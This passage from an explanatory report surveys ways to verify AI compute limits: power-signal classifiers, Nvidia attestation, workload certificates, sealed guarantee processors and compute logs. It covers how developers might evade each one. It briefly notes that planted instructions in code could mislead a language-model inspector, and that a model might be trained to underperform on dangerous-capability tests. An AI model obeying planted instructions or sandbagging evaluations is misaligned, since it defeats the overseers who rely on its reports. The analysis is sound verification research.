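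Rahman and Tajdari published a much harder test two months later. They took one reading a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, covering power, temperature, utilisation, clock speeds, memory use and traffic with the rest of the server. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. The workloads included training models of up to 70 billion weights, serving models of up to 671 billion, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier to detect them.

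In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of an H200 and recorded changes in the current for five seconds at a time. An operator can forge a counter reading in software, but has to change the computation itself to change this signal.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, in groups of up to eight chips | One Nvidia H200 |
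| Readings per second | 1 from each of nine counters | 10 million from one probe |
| Workloads | About 150, in 1,404 runs | 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, in 930 recordings, plus 680 of disguised training |
| Features calculated from each recording | 166 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Accuracy on workloads or models missing from the examples | 97.6% | 97% |
| Detection of disguises missing from the examples | 92% on average, 43% for the hardest | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |

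Adding a rule that searches for the optimizer's power dip raised Gargiulo and Kulp's weakest result to at least 98 per cent, but it also caused some more false alarms on new recordings. Developers can disguise training, but doing so makes it less efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggested that the efficiency loss might be 20 per cent, while Gargiulo and Kulp measured it at 28 to 69 per cent.

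These results are impressive for such crude signals, but the test conditions differed from those in a working data centre. Rahman and Tajdari did not test serving to many users at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp's serving recordings cover only prompt processing, not text generation. Neither team tested more than eight chips together. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, which should look more like serving than other training does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that an external meter can detect training hidden in a declared serving workload, but only if the training is synchronous, meaning that all the chips complete each step together.

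The counters also need protection from tampering. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress them. They propose sending the chip random puzzles and timing its answers, since a chip busy with other work will answer late. This could test whether a supposedly idle chip is really idle, but it doesn't identify the other work.

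A second, independent meter makes forgery harder. Rahman and Tajdari attached a plug-in meter to a desktop machine and found that the chip's own power counter tracked ordinary workloads well. Some disguises made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary work, and only the plug-in meter recorded the difference.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

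A verifier could use energy readings to bound the total amount of computing instead of classifying workloads, but the bound would be imprecise because the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could go undetected even with a perfect power meter, assuming that the declared work ran. On an Nvidia A100, an operation in a common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A reading that matches the declared work alone could therefore also come from the same amount of declared work using less energy per operation, plus hidden work.

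If declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the hidden work, also as a share of capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b  and  γ × (1 − h).

The left-hand expression is the limit set by energy. Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it is not computing. The right-hand expression is the limit set by time, where γ is how much faster the hidden operations can run. With the measured values (r_hidden = 0.51 picojoules, b = 0.26, γ = 2), the worst case comes at h = 0.42:

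0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden operations use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. Real schedules may never reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 41 per cent in a test. The limit falls to 5.9 per cent under several further conditions, one of which is that the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed. No deployable method yet allows this.

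At 10^15 operations per second, the developer's 10,000 chips could perform about 3.2×10^26 operations in a year. If the A100 percentages held for H100s, 41 per cent of that total would be 1.3×10^26, enough for a forbidden run, while 5.9 per cent would be only 1.9×10^25. This comparison probably overstates what a cheat could do, because the hidden operations used whole numbers, which a developer is unlikely to use to train a leading model. Even so, a power meter is a weak check on total compute unless the verifier has other evidence.

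### When the alarm is false

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3 per cent of recordings of other work as training. That seems low until the verifier applies it to a population in which cheating is rare. Consider an example with invented numbers, apart from the error rates, which are close to theirs. An authority monitors 2,000 groups of chips that their owners have declared as serving, and four of the groups are secretly training. The classifier flags 99 per cent of training and 3 per cent of everything else:

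| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly training | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Honest | 60 | 1,936 | 1,996 |

Only one alarm in 16 is genuine. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.2 per cent for half of the alarms to be genuine.

The published rate also applies to a single 30-second recording, and a chip produces 2,880 of those a day. A verifier can reduce random errors by combining many recordings before raising an alarm. This helps little if a permitted workload resembles training, because the same error will recur all day.

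An honest developer that triggers an alarm may have to reveal its real workload to clear itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead demonstrate a different, harmless workload that triggers the same alarm. This would prove that the alarm can be wrong, which the verifier already knew, but not what the developer was running at the time. A developer that really was training could also find a harmless example.

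Bayes' rule shows how little the demonstration should change the verifier's mind:

odds of cheating afterwards = odds before × P(example | cheating) / P(example | honest).

In the invented case, the odds of cheating after an alarm are 4 to 60. If every honest developer and nine in ten cheats can produce a harmless example, producing one changes the odds to 3.6 to 60 and lowers the probability of cheating only from 6.3 to 5.7 per cent. The demonstration would be stronger evidence if it had to reproduce the flagged recording closely, on the same chips and for the same length of time, but a closer match would also reveal more about the original workload. The examples are more useful for improving the classifier, which the verifier could then apply to the flagged recording again.

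Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which an inspector reads the developer's serving code once while recording the chips' power draw, then leaves and afterwards monitors only whether the power draw still matches. This should cause fewer false alarms because the inspector compares the power draw with that of one approved workload instead of everything a chip might do. However, the developer must disclose its code, and would have to do so again whenever it changed its model or serving software enough to alter the pattern.

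### The same signals as a leak

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the counters give no access to weights, training data or code. That is true of direct access, but an analyst can infer a good deal from physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite side-channel attacks that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. Kimpson and colleagues report that researchers have also recovered architectures from power and energy counters that ordinary software can read.

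Even one reading a second can expose the size of a model. Suppose the power record shows that 4,000 chips complete a training step every 10 seconds. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, a step takes 1.6×10^19 FLOP. At six FLOP per weight per token, a rival who guesses that each step processes 16 million tokens would conclude that the model has

1.6×10^19 / (6 × 1.6×10^7) ≈ 170 billion weights.

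If a guess is off by a factor of two, the answer will be off by the same factor, but a competitor would still find that answer valuable.

A verifier can reduce the leak by taking fewer readings. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, classification accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. Classification therefore didn't require most of the fine detail in the original recordings, though that detail might have helped someone trying to reconstruct the model.

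### Sending the verdict instead of the readings

Nine counters on each of 10,000 chips, read once per second, produce 7.8 billion readings a day. Sending these to the verifier, as Fleet Intelligence sends similar readings to Nvidia, would let the verifier investigate anything suspicious and compare sites, but the readings could be misused or stolen. Alternatively, a classifier on a sealed device in the data centre could report the answer to one question every three months, such as whether any of the 6,000 serving chips had been used for training. More frequent reports would help the verifier work out when the developer's runs took place.

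Both arrangements need signed readings with nonces, from counters that the operator can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari add that the classifier itself needs secure boot, or the operator could replace it with one that labels everything as serving. The developer worries that an updated classifier can test for something else, such as whether a model exceeds a certain size, so both sides should have to approve each update.

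The readings can stay on the developer's own disks if the device sends the verifier a hash commitment to them each day. If a dispute arises, an inspector can then examine the readings on site or run a better classifier on them there.

### A language model as inspector

Petrie and Aarne also propose having a language model inspect the logs. It would run inside the data centre, on the monitored chips or on separate secure hardware, and review usage statistics and records of the programs the chips ran. Because it runs locally, the developer can check that nothing else leaves the site. They suggest it could spot more sophisticated camouflage than a simple classifier can, and would get better as AI improves.

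The proposal is most attractive for settling false alarms. A developer could show the model the real workload, with code and an explanation, and the verifier would receive only the conclusion. This would avoid the need for either the harmless example or a human inspector. However, Petrie and Aarne report no experiment with it, and the model would be relying on material written by the suspected party. A dishonest developer could plant misleading comments or instructions in the code, testing them on a copy of the model until one worked. The developer would also have to trust that the verifier had not trained the model to respond to a hidden signal.

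The model's answer should be limited to a few fixed options, because a written explanation could leak secrets through its wording. The model would also have access to far more sensitive material than a power classifier, so a break-in at the sealed device would do more damage. The model would be best used only after an alarm, with a human inspector available if either side disputes the result.

### Secret classifiers and treaties

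An evader can disguise its workload much better if it knows how the classifier works. When Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the internal details of their classifier, the detection rate fell to 6 per cent in the worst case. Retraining the classifier on some of the new disguises raised detection of the others to between 43 and 87 per cent. A domestic regulator therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret, much as tax authorities don't publish exactly what triggers an audit.

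A secret classifier is a poor fit for a treaty. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep its details from a hostile state, and some agreements depend on openness about the mechanism. A state also can't confirm that a secret classifier checks only for what was agreed, or properly contest an alarm without knowing its basis. Warhead inspectors refuse to accept this kind of black box. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that states that don't trust the monitoring may demand full visibility into each other's workloads, or may have the chips switched off under inspection, which would also end the income from serving models.

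An open classifier can still deter cheating if the parties agree to improve it over time. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodically applying the updated version to old logs, so that a developer who gets past today's classifier could still be caught by a later one. This deters only developers who fear being caught after they have already trained the model. Rechecking old logs also exposes honest developers to new false alarms about work they did years earlier, so the agreement should limit how far back the checks can go and require developers to keep the evidence for that long.

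## Confidential computing: signed statements about what a GPU ran

A power classifier has to infer from outside what a chip is doing, but recent Nvidia chips can sign a statement about the software they run. This is part of Nvidia's confidential computing features, which cloud customers use to hide their models and data from whoever owns the machine. A verifier can reuse the signed statement as evidence, though the statement alone does not show that a developer followed a rule.

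### One attested job, step by step

Take a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPUs (Nvidia's type of AI chip) and an Intel CPU, the ordinary processor that loads programs and sends work to the GPUs. The GPUs cannot protect a job alone, because everything they receive passes through the CPU. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks both together. Combined with Nvidia's own account in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the procedure runs as follows:

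1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU. Software, firmware and the host machine never see it.
2. When the server starts, secure boot restricts the GPU to approved firmware. The GPU records measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
3. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. It encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, and measures the software that the machine loads at launch.
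4. The virtual machine and the GPUs exchange keys and encrypt the data that passes between them.
5. The virtual machine collects a signed report from the CPU and one from each GPU, with a nonce to show that they are new, and sends them to Intel's service.
6. Intel's service checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's. Nvidia's service compares them with its reference values for firmware and drivers, and checks that the certificates are still valid.
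7. Nvidia's service signs the result, and Intel's service includes it in a signed statement of its own.
8. The owner of the model releases the decryption keys to the virtual machine, and the job begins.

Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow the work that follows. One request covers up to eight GPUs, so the developer with 10,000 chips would need at least 1,250 requests. Fleet Intelligence does not attest H100s, but Intel's service does.

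### What the signed report proves

Intel publishes a sample report for two Blackwell GPUs. These are its main entries for each chip:

| Entry | Value in the sample | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model and identifier | GB100, with a 48-digit number | Which chip signed the report |
| Nonce | Matches | The report is new |
| Secure boot | On | The chip accepted only approved firmware |
| Debugging | Disabled | Nobody is looking inside through the debugging interface |
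| Firmware and driver | Match the reference values | Nobody has altered them |
| Certificates | Valid | Nvidia has not withdrawn its approval |

All of these entries describe the chip and its supporting software, so a developer training a model with 2×10^26 FLOP would get the same result as one using 10^25. Nvidia cautions on its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, that the technology "does not certify a workload by itself".

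The CPU's report comes closer because it includes a measurement of the software in the virtual machine. If that software is one fixed program, the verifier can compare the measurement with the program's fingerprint and know which code started. But if it is a general-purpose system that will run any script the developer types in later, the measurement identifies only the system, not the scripts.

Nvidia and Intel have never seen the developer's own code, so they cannot supply reference values for it. The verifier could calculate these values from code that both sides have read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests a more private method, in which the two sides simulate a compliant system start-up on hardware that hides the code from the verifier.

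The owner can also turn the protection off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares speeds on one server with the protection on and off. A report on one job is therefore no evidence of what the same chips did at other times.

### Certificates that connect code, data and weights

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which the developer's chips sign a record of how they produced a result. In a simple version, the certificate for a training job would be

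Sign( H(code), H(data), H(starting weights), H(finished weights), FLOP, chip identities ),

where H is a hash function. A program inside the protected environment calculates the fingerprints as the job runs, so the developer cannot attach one job's record to another job's weights. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

The fingerprints also let a verifier connect one job to the next. Suppose the developer trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and later resumes training for another 6×10^25. Each job is under the limit of 10^26, but the final weights of the first job have the same fingerprint as the starting weights of the second, so the verifier can add the two and find 1.2×10^26. The developer might try to hide the connection by altering a single weight between jobs, which changes the fingerprint. The verifier should therefore accept starting weights only if they have their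 own certificate or if the program generated them at random.

A fingerprint hides the data behind it unless the verifier can guess that data. For instance, a verifier could hash a well-known public dataset and look for a match. The program can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing.

Making sure that the certificate covers the real weights and data is harder. Under the proposal, the developer declares whether a job is training or serving and which parts of memory hold the weights and data, and system software checks the declaration. A dishonest developer could hide the real weights in harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears among the incoming files. The software could look for typical patterns, such as the constant exchange of weight updates during training. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved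 research problems. Chips without the certificate software could also join the cluster and do unrecorded work, so each chip would have to check the others before exchanging data with them.

A developer could also withhold a certificate. To guard against this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in protected storage, or the authority could make the next permit depend on receiving them. The verifier can also compare the certificates with the total chip time available. In a year, 10,000 chips have 87.6 million chip-hours. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second, the developer's largest model accounts for 41.7 million of them. If all the developer's certificates account for 80 million, 7.6 million are unexplained. In those hours, the chips could have performed 1.1×10^25 FLOP, or 2.7×10^25 at the higher speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Even if the developer used all of the larger amount on its largest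 model, that model's total would reach only 8.7×10^25 FLOP, so the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips were doing in the unexplained hours.

The certificates would still show the verifier the size of every run. To avoid this, a second attested program on the developer's site could read all the certificates and add up the compute used for each model. The verifier would receive only a signed yes or no on whether any model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, along with the chip identities and the program's fingerprint.

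### Testing secret weights and releasing only a score

A similar arrangement can show that a model was given a safety test. The developer and the verifier both read the test program in advance and calculate its fingerprint. The program starts in a protected environment, and each side checks the signed report. The developer then sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the verifier sends the key to its encrypted questions. The program runs the model on the questions, grades the answers, and signs the score together with the fingerprints of the weights and the test.

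A score from 0 to 100 contains at most log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information, far too few to copy a model of 671 billion weights, which contains 5.4 trillion bits at one byte per weight. A verifier could still use its questions to learn one valuable fact, such as whether the developer trained on a particular document, and the developer can't check for this because it never sees the questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program should let the verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights, and that the result could be just pass or fail. The verifier could also show the developer more of the test, but this would make it easier for the developer to cheat.

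The model's architecture is harder to keep secret, because the program has to contain the code that runs the model. The developer could supply that code in encrypted form, but the verifier would then have to trust code it had never read. Such code might recognise the test and switch to a weaker model. If both sides insist on reading the whole program, this is what each gives up:

| Party | Discloses to the other side | Keeps secret |
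|---|---|---|
| Developer | The architecture, a fingerprint of the weights and the score | The weights, training data and training code |
| Verifier | The test program and its method of marking | The questions and correct answers |

The result applies only to the weights that the program tested, so a developer could submit a harmless model and serve a different one. Certificates from the serving chips could show that their answers came from the tested weights. The procedure also can't detect whether a developer has trained a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem and say such training is hard to rule out without looking into the developer's methods.

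There have been a few trials. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside a protected environment. The prototype showed that the procedure works, but it did not have to protect a valuable secret, because Meta publishes that model's weights.

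NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing commercially on Blackwell chips to protect proprietary model weights in equipment on customers' premises. This is good evidence that some developers will trust a protected environment with their weights, but weaker evidence that a verifier should trust the signed reports, because these customers have no reason to forge them.

### From one GPU to a rack

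In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. Nvidia has since added this support in stages, and the protection still differs between GPU generations.

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for H100s and H200s lets one confidential virtual machine control a server's eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. To improve performance, this mode leaves the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted. In the running example, someone with access to the hardware might therefore read or alter the developer's data as it moves between GPUs.

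Blackwell chips have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but software support came later. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed the B200 only for single-GPU jobs. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU use for both the B200 and the B300.

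Protection has also expanded to whole racks. Vera Rubin NVL72, from Nvidia's newest generation, combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them into a single security domain. Nvidia describes it as the first protected environment on this scale. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential-computing services, lists Confidential Bare Metal as an option for existing racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

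Confidential Bare Metal is a poor fit for compliance checking. "Bare metal" means the customer controls the machine directly instead of using a virtual machine on it. Super Protocol notes that customers have to build and secure the operating system and all the other software themselves. A developer that rents its machines may welcome this because it keeps the cloud company out, but a verifier would have to examine much more software written by the party it is checking.

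One protected group is enough to test most models. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so a model of 671 billion weights fits easily at one byte per weight. But any training run near the limit has to combine many groups. The developer's fleet would form 1,250 servers of eight GPUs or 139 racks of 72. Each group would sign its own reports, and the certificates would have to show that all the groups worked on the same job.

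Confidential mode also slows the connections between servers. A network card can normally read and write a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this on their B200 server, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. The encrypted path between the CPU and each GPU carries about 10 GB/s, a fifth of what an H100 can normally exchange with the wider cluster. A new standard called TDISP could bring network cards inside the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid's hardware and drivers did not yet support it. They did not measure jobs running on several servers, so the slowdown for a training run on thousands of chips remains unknown.

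### The cost in speed

Within one server the cost is clearer. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on up to eight B200s with the protection on and off:

| Job | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14% |
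| Serving on one GPU with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Confidential computing barely slows the calculations within a chip, but it adds time when data or commands move between chips. This delay matters more for training than for serving a model, because chips that train together exchange far more data.

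In the worst serving result, the software had to wait at every step for the newest token to travel from the GPU to the CPU, instead of preparing the next step in the meantime. Asad and Grunseid cut that slowdown to under 1 per cent by changing the software. Sending the GPU many small commands causes a separate slowdown. Each command took 15.7 microseconds with protection on, compared with 3.45 without it. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 4 per cent longer when it bundled them.

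NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which agrees with the best serving results but does not describe training. If the 13 per cent slowdown applied to the whole fleet, the developer's largest model would take 197 days to train instead of 174. This slowdown is well above the 5 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would accept, so many would probably object to running all their training this way. It matters much less for a safety test, which is a serving job of limited length.

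Protection also disables the tools that trace individual operations on the GPU, because they could leak protected data. The verifier therefore can't use those tools to count operations, and the attested program has to count them itself.

### Dependence on the chipmakers

Every signed report depends on keys and reference values that Nvidia or Intel controls. If either company approved a fake chip or a doctored version of its firmware, the verifier could not tell from the report. A US regulator may accept this risk, but China would have good reason not to, because the US government could pressure both companies.

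Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could take over the authority to approve firmware, and that inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips to compare them with the published design. Both would need the chipmakers' cooperation. Attackers could also steal a GPU's key. In Intel's sample, the GPU's own certificate expires on December 31, 9999, so they could use the key indefinitely unless someone noticed the theft and Nvidia revoked the certificate.

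An outage at a checking service can also stop an honest developer from proving anything. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error instead of a statement. A customer can run the comparison locally, but still needs Nvidia's reference values and its list of revoked certificates. Nvidia offers software that stores copies of both on the customer's systems. The copies help during an outage but may lack the most recent revocations.

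Using the services discloses some information to Nvidia. Its terms, updated in September (NVIDIA, 2026), allow it to collect attestation data, the customer's internet address, and keys and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. Nvidia may use these to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting, and promises to delete them when it no longer needs them. Commercial users must buy a licence, keep records of their use and allow Nvidia to audit them.

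None of this includes weights or training data, but Nvidia could learn the fleet's size and approximate location. It could also infer when large jobs begin, because 1,250 servers requesting attestation on the same morning would suggest that a major run was starting. The developer can hide the timing by attesting on fixed dates, whether or not it has a new job, or by running the comparison locally with stored reference values.

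### When the owner is the suspect

Nvidia designed this protection for parties that work together but distrust each other. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a model owner who fears that the data centre operator will copy the model's weights, an operator who fears malicious code from tenants, and customers who trust neither with their data. Each party has reason to make the protection work against the others.

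In compliance checking, the developer may own the building, the servers, the model and the data. It would want the signing key, because it could then produce false reports on any computer. It has no need to break into the protected memory, which contains its own work. A cloud company that opened its customers' servers would risk its business, but a developer can experiment on its own chips for months unobserved.

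In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract such keys from protected CPU environments. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Software attacks are also a concern. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but fixing those in the silicon would mean replacing the chips. Replacing the developer's 10,000 chips would cost $300 million at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

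The damage from a stolen key depends on what the developer wants to fake. A single false report is enough to invent a test score. Hiding a forbidden training run is much harder if the verifier limits each chip identity to the work one chip could do. At the ordinary rate, a chip performs 1.26×10^22 FLOP in a year, so hiding 10^26 FLOP in that time would require false certificates from about 7,900 chips, or 990 servers. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding evidence of the attack if someone has to open each server by hand, but the per-chip limit gives no protection if the developer finds a software flaw that works on every server at once.

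Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current and next-generation AI chips to fall short of what an international agreement needs. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial firms, other non-state groups and states. Today's technology is much more useful against commercial firms than against the other two. A domestic regulator could reasonably rely on signed reports from a commercial developer if it also made unannounced inspections and imposed heavy fines for opening a server. A state that expected a military advantage from cheating would be harder to deter, and the verifier would need guards or a sealed enclosure to keep the owner away from the hardware.

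## FlexHEG: a separate processor that checks rules beside the chip

Confidential computing requires trusting a chipmaker's closed design and trusting the owner not to tamper with the hardware. FlexHEG tries to remove both weaknesses. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a much simpler "guarantee processor" that checks the rules. The developer's data would stay inside, and only a signed statement of whether the rules were followed would need to leave.

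The guarantee processor should be easier to trust than the AI chip because it can be small and doesn't need to contain trade secrets. Its designers can publish everything, and states that distrust each other can take random units from the production line and compare them with the published design.

### Where the guarantee processor sits

In the most secure arrangement, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a processor placed there an interlock. It can read whatever enters or leaves the chip, encrypt the outgoing data and block anything that breaks a rule. It treats the AI chip as a black box, so one design could work with chips from several companies without any of them disclosing how their chips work.

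A sensor beside the chip would be easier to build, but an owner could send it false readings while the chip worked normally. This is harder to do with an interlock because it inspects the same data that the chip uses.

The drawback is that an interlock must be fast, and how fast depends on where it sits. An H100's link to the wider network carries 128 GB/s, while its memory traffic is more than 20 times as heavy. An interlock on the memory path could monitor the most data but would be the hardest to build. To reduce the guarantee processor's load, dedicated circuits could move and encrypt the data while the processor reads samples from a buffer. The processor would still need some computing power to check the chip's arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of its 192 main computing units.

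States might not agree on a single design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock down if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could falsify a result alone, and other countries could trust the device unless they thought the blocs were colluding. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

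### Tamper evidence for verification, tamper response for enforcement

Tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as someone inspects the enclosures. A developer that opens them to falsify a compute count succeeds only if the verifier believes the result, so the scheme fails if an inspector finds a broken seal. Suppose the developer had opened about 7,900 of 10,000 enclosures, the number it needs to hide a forbidden run within a year, and each one showed signs of tampering. An inspector who examined three enclosures at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been opened.

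Enforcement requires more than seals that reveal tampering. Suppose the chips block the training of any model beyond 10^26 FLOP, and a state openly abandons the agreement. It can cut open the enclosures, remove the guarantee processors and start training. Other states would learn nothing new from the broken seals. To prevent this, the enclosure must respond to tampering by disabling the AI chip before the attacker reaches the guarantee processor.

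Tamper evidence can use seals and cameras like those that nuclear inspectors use. A tamper response needs sensors that are always on, and so a battery. A fine conducting mesh in the walls is one option, because a drill that cuts the mesh changes its electrical resistance. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the chip when the alarm goes off:

- Capacitors release a surge of voltage into critical parts of the chip. A manufacturer could add these to existing designs without changing the main chip.
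- Thousands of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently closes, put the chip's circuits into a configuration that cannot work. The manufacturer has to design these into the chip.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns at great heat, destroys components on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. This protects the owner from a hostile update, but not from a faulty sensor. If one device in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a developer with 10,000 chips would lose ten a year, or about $300,000 at $30,000 each.

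Sealed enclosures also make cooling and repairs difficult. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the wall without an opening that tools could fit through. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the developer's fleet would have more than five interruptions a day. A restart would fix some of them, but others would require new parts, and opening an enclosure to install those parts looks much like tampering. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but technicians would have to open it more often, and an attacker who got inside would reach every chip in the rack.

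Small security modules with tamper responses have existed for decades. Four current devices, from IBM and Private Machines, hold the highest rating under the US government's FIPS-140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. This is a good reason to start with verification, which doesn't require every enclosure to withstand a determined attack.

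### Counting the compute behind a model

To verify the developer's claim, the guarantee processors need to know how much computing contributed to each model. Petrie and Aarne propose a running count that travels with the data:

1. Each chip powers off for long enough to lose everything in its memory, then starts again.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
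3. As the chip works, the interlock adds the chip's FLOP to this count.
4. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a receipt containing its whole log, which lists every chip that could have contributed to the data and how much each had done.
5. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already listed, it keeps the higher of the two figures.

The log lists each chip separately because a single running total would count the same work several times. Suppose chip A performs 4 units of computing and sends the result to chips B and C. B performs 3 units on it and C performs 2. Both send their results back to A, which performs 1 more unit to combine them, so the true total is 10.

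| Event | Single running total | Log with a count for each chip | Sum of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 4 units | 4 | A 4 | 4 |
| B receives A's result and performs 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | A 4, B 3 | 7 |
| C receives A's result and performs 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | A 4, C 2 | 6 |
| A receives both results | 4 + 7 + 6 = 17 | A 4, B 3, C 2 | 9 |
| A performs 1 more unit | 18 | A 5, B 3, C 2 | 10 |

The single total reaches 18 because it includes A's first 4 units three times. Keeping only the largest incoming total would instead undercount the work. A would take B's 7, add 1 and report 8, which leaves out C's work.

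Chips in a training run exchange data at every step, so the double counting would grow quickly. If three chips each performed one unit of work per step and sent their running totals to the other two, each would report about 1.7 billion units after its 20th unit. The correct total is 58, made up of 20 units of its own and 19 from each of the others.

With separate counts, if L_j(i) is the figure for chip *i* in log *j*, the total behind a combined result is

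total = Σ_i max_j L_j(i).

Taking the maximum is safe because a chip's count only goes up during a session, so the higher figure already includes the lower one.

The developer's largest model took 6×10^25 FLOP, an average of 6×10^21 from each of its 10,000 chips. At the end of the run, a guarantee processor adds up the log, compares the total with 10^26 and signs a statement that the model with this fingerprint took less than 10^26 FLOP. The verifier does not learn the exact total, the dates or the number of chips. The developer keeps the detailed log, which is also signed, in case it later combines this model with other results that used some of the same computation.

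The developer's claim covers all its models. Petrie and colleagues say the records could also show that no model above a limit was ever trained on a particular set of devices. For example, each guarantee processor could store the highest total in any log it has handled, and once a year every device on the register would sign a statement that this figure is still below 10^26.

The logs are small enough to send with the data. A session number takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a log for 10,000 chips is about 280 kilobytes. For a million chips it would be about 30 megabytes, while chips exchange gigabytes in training.

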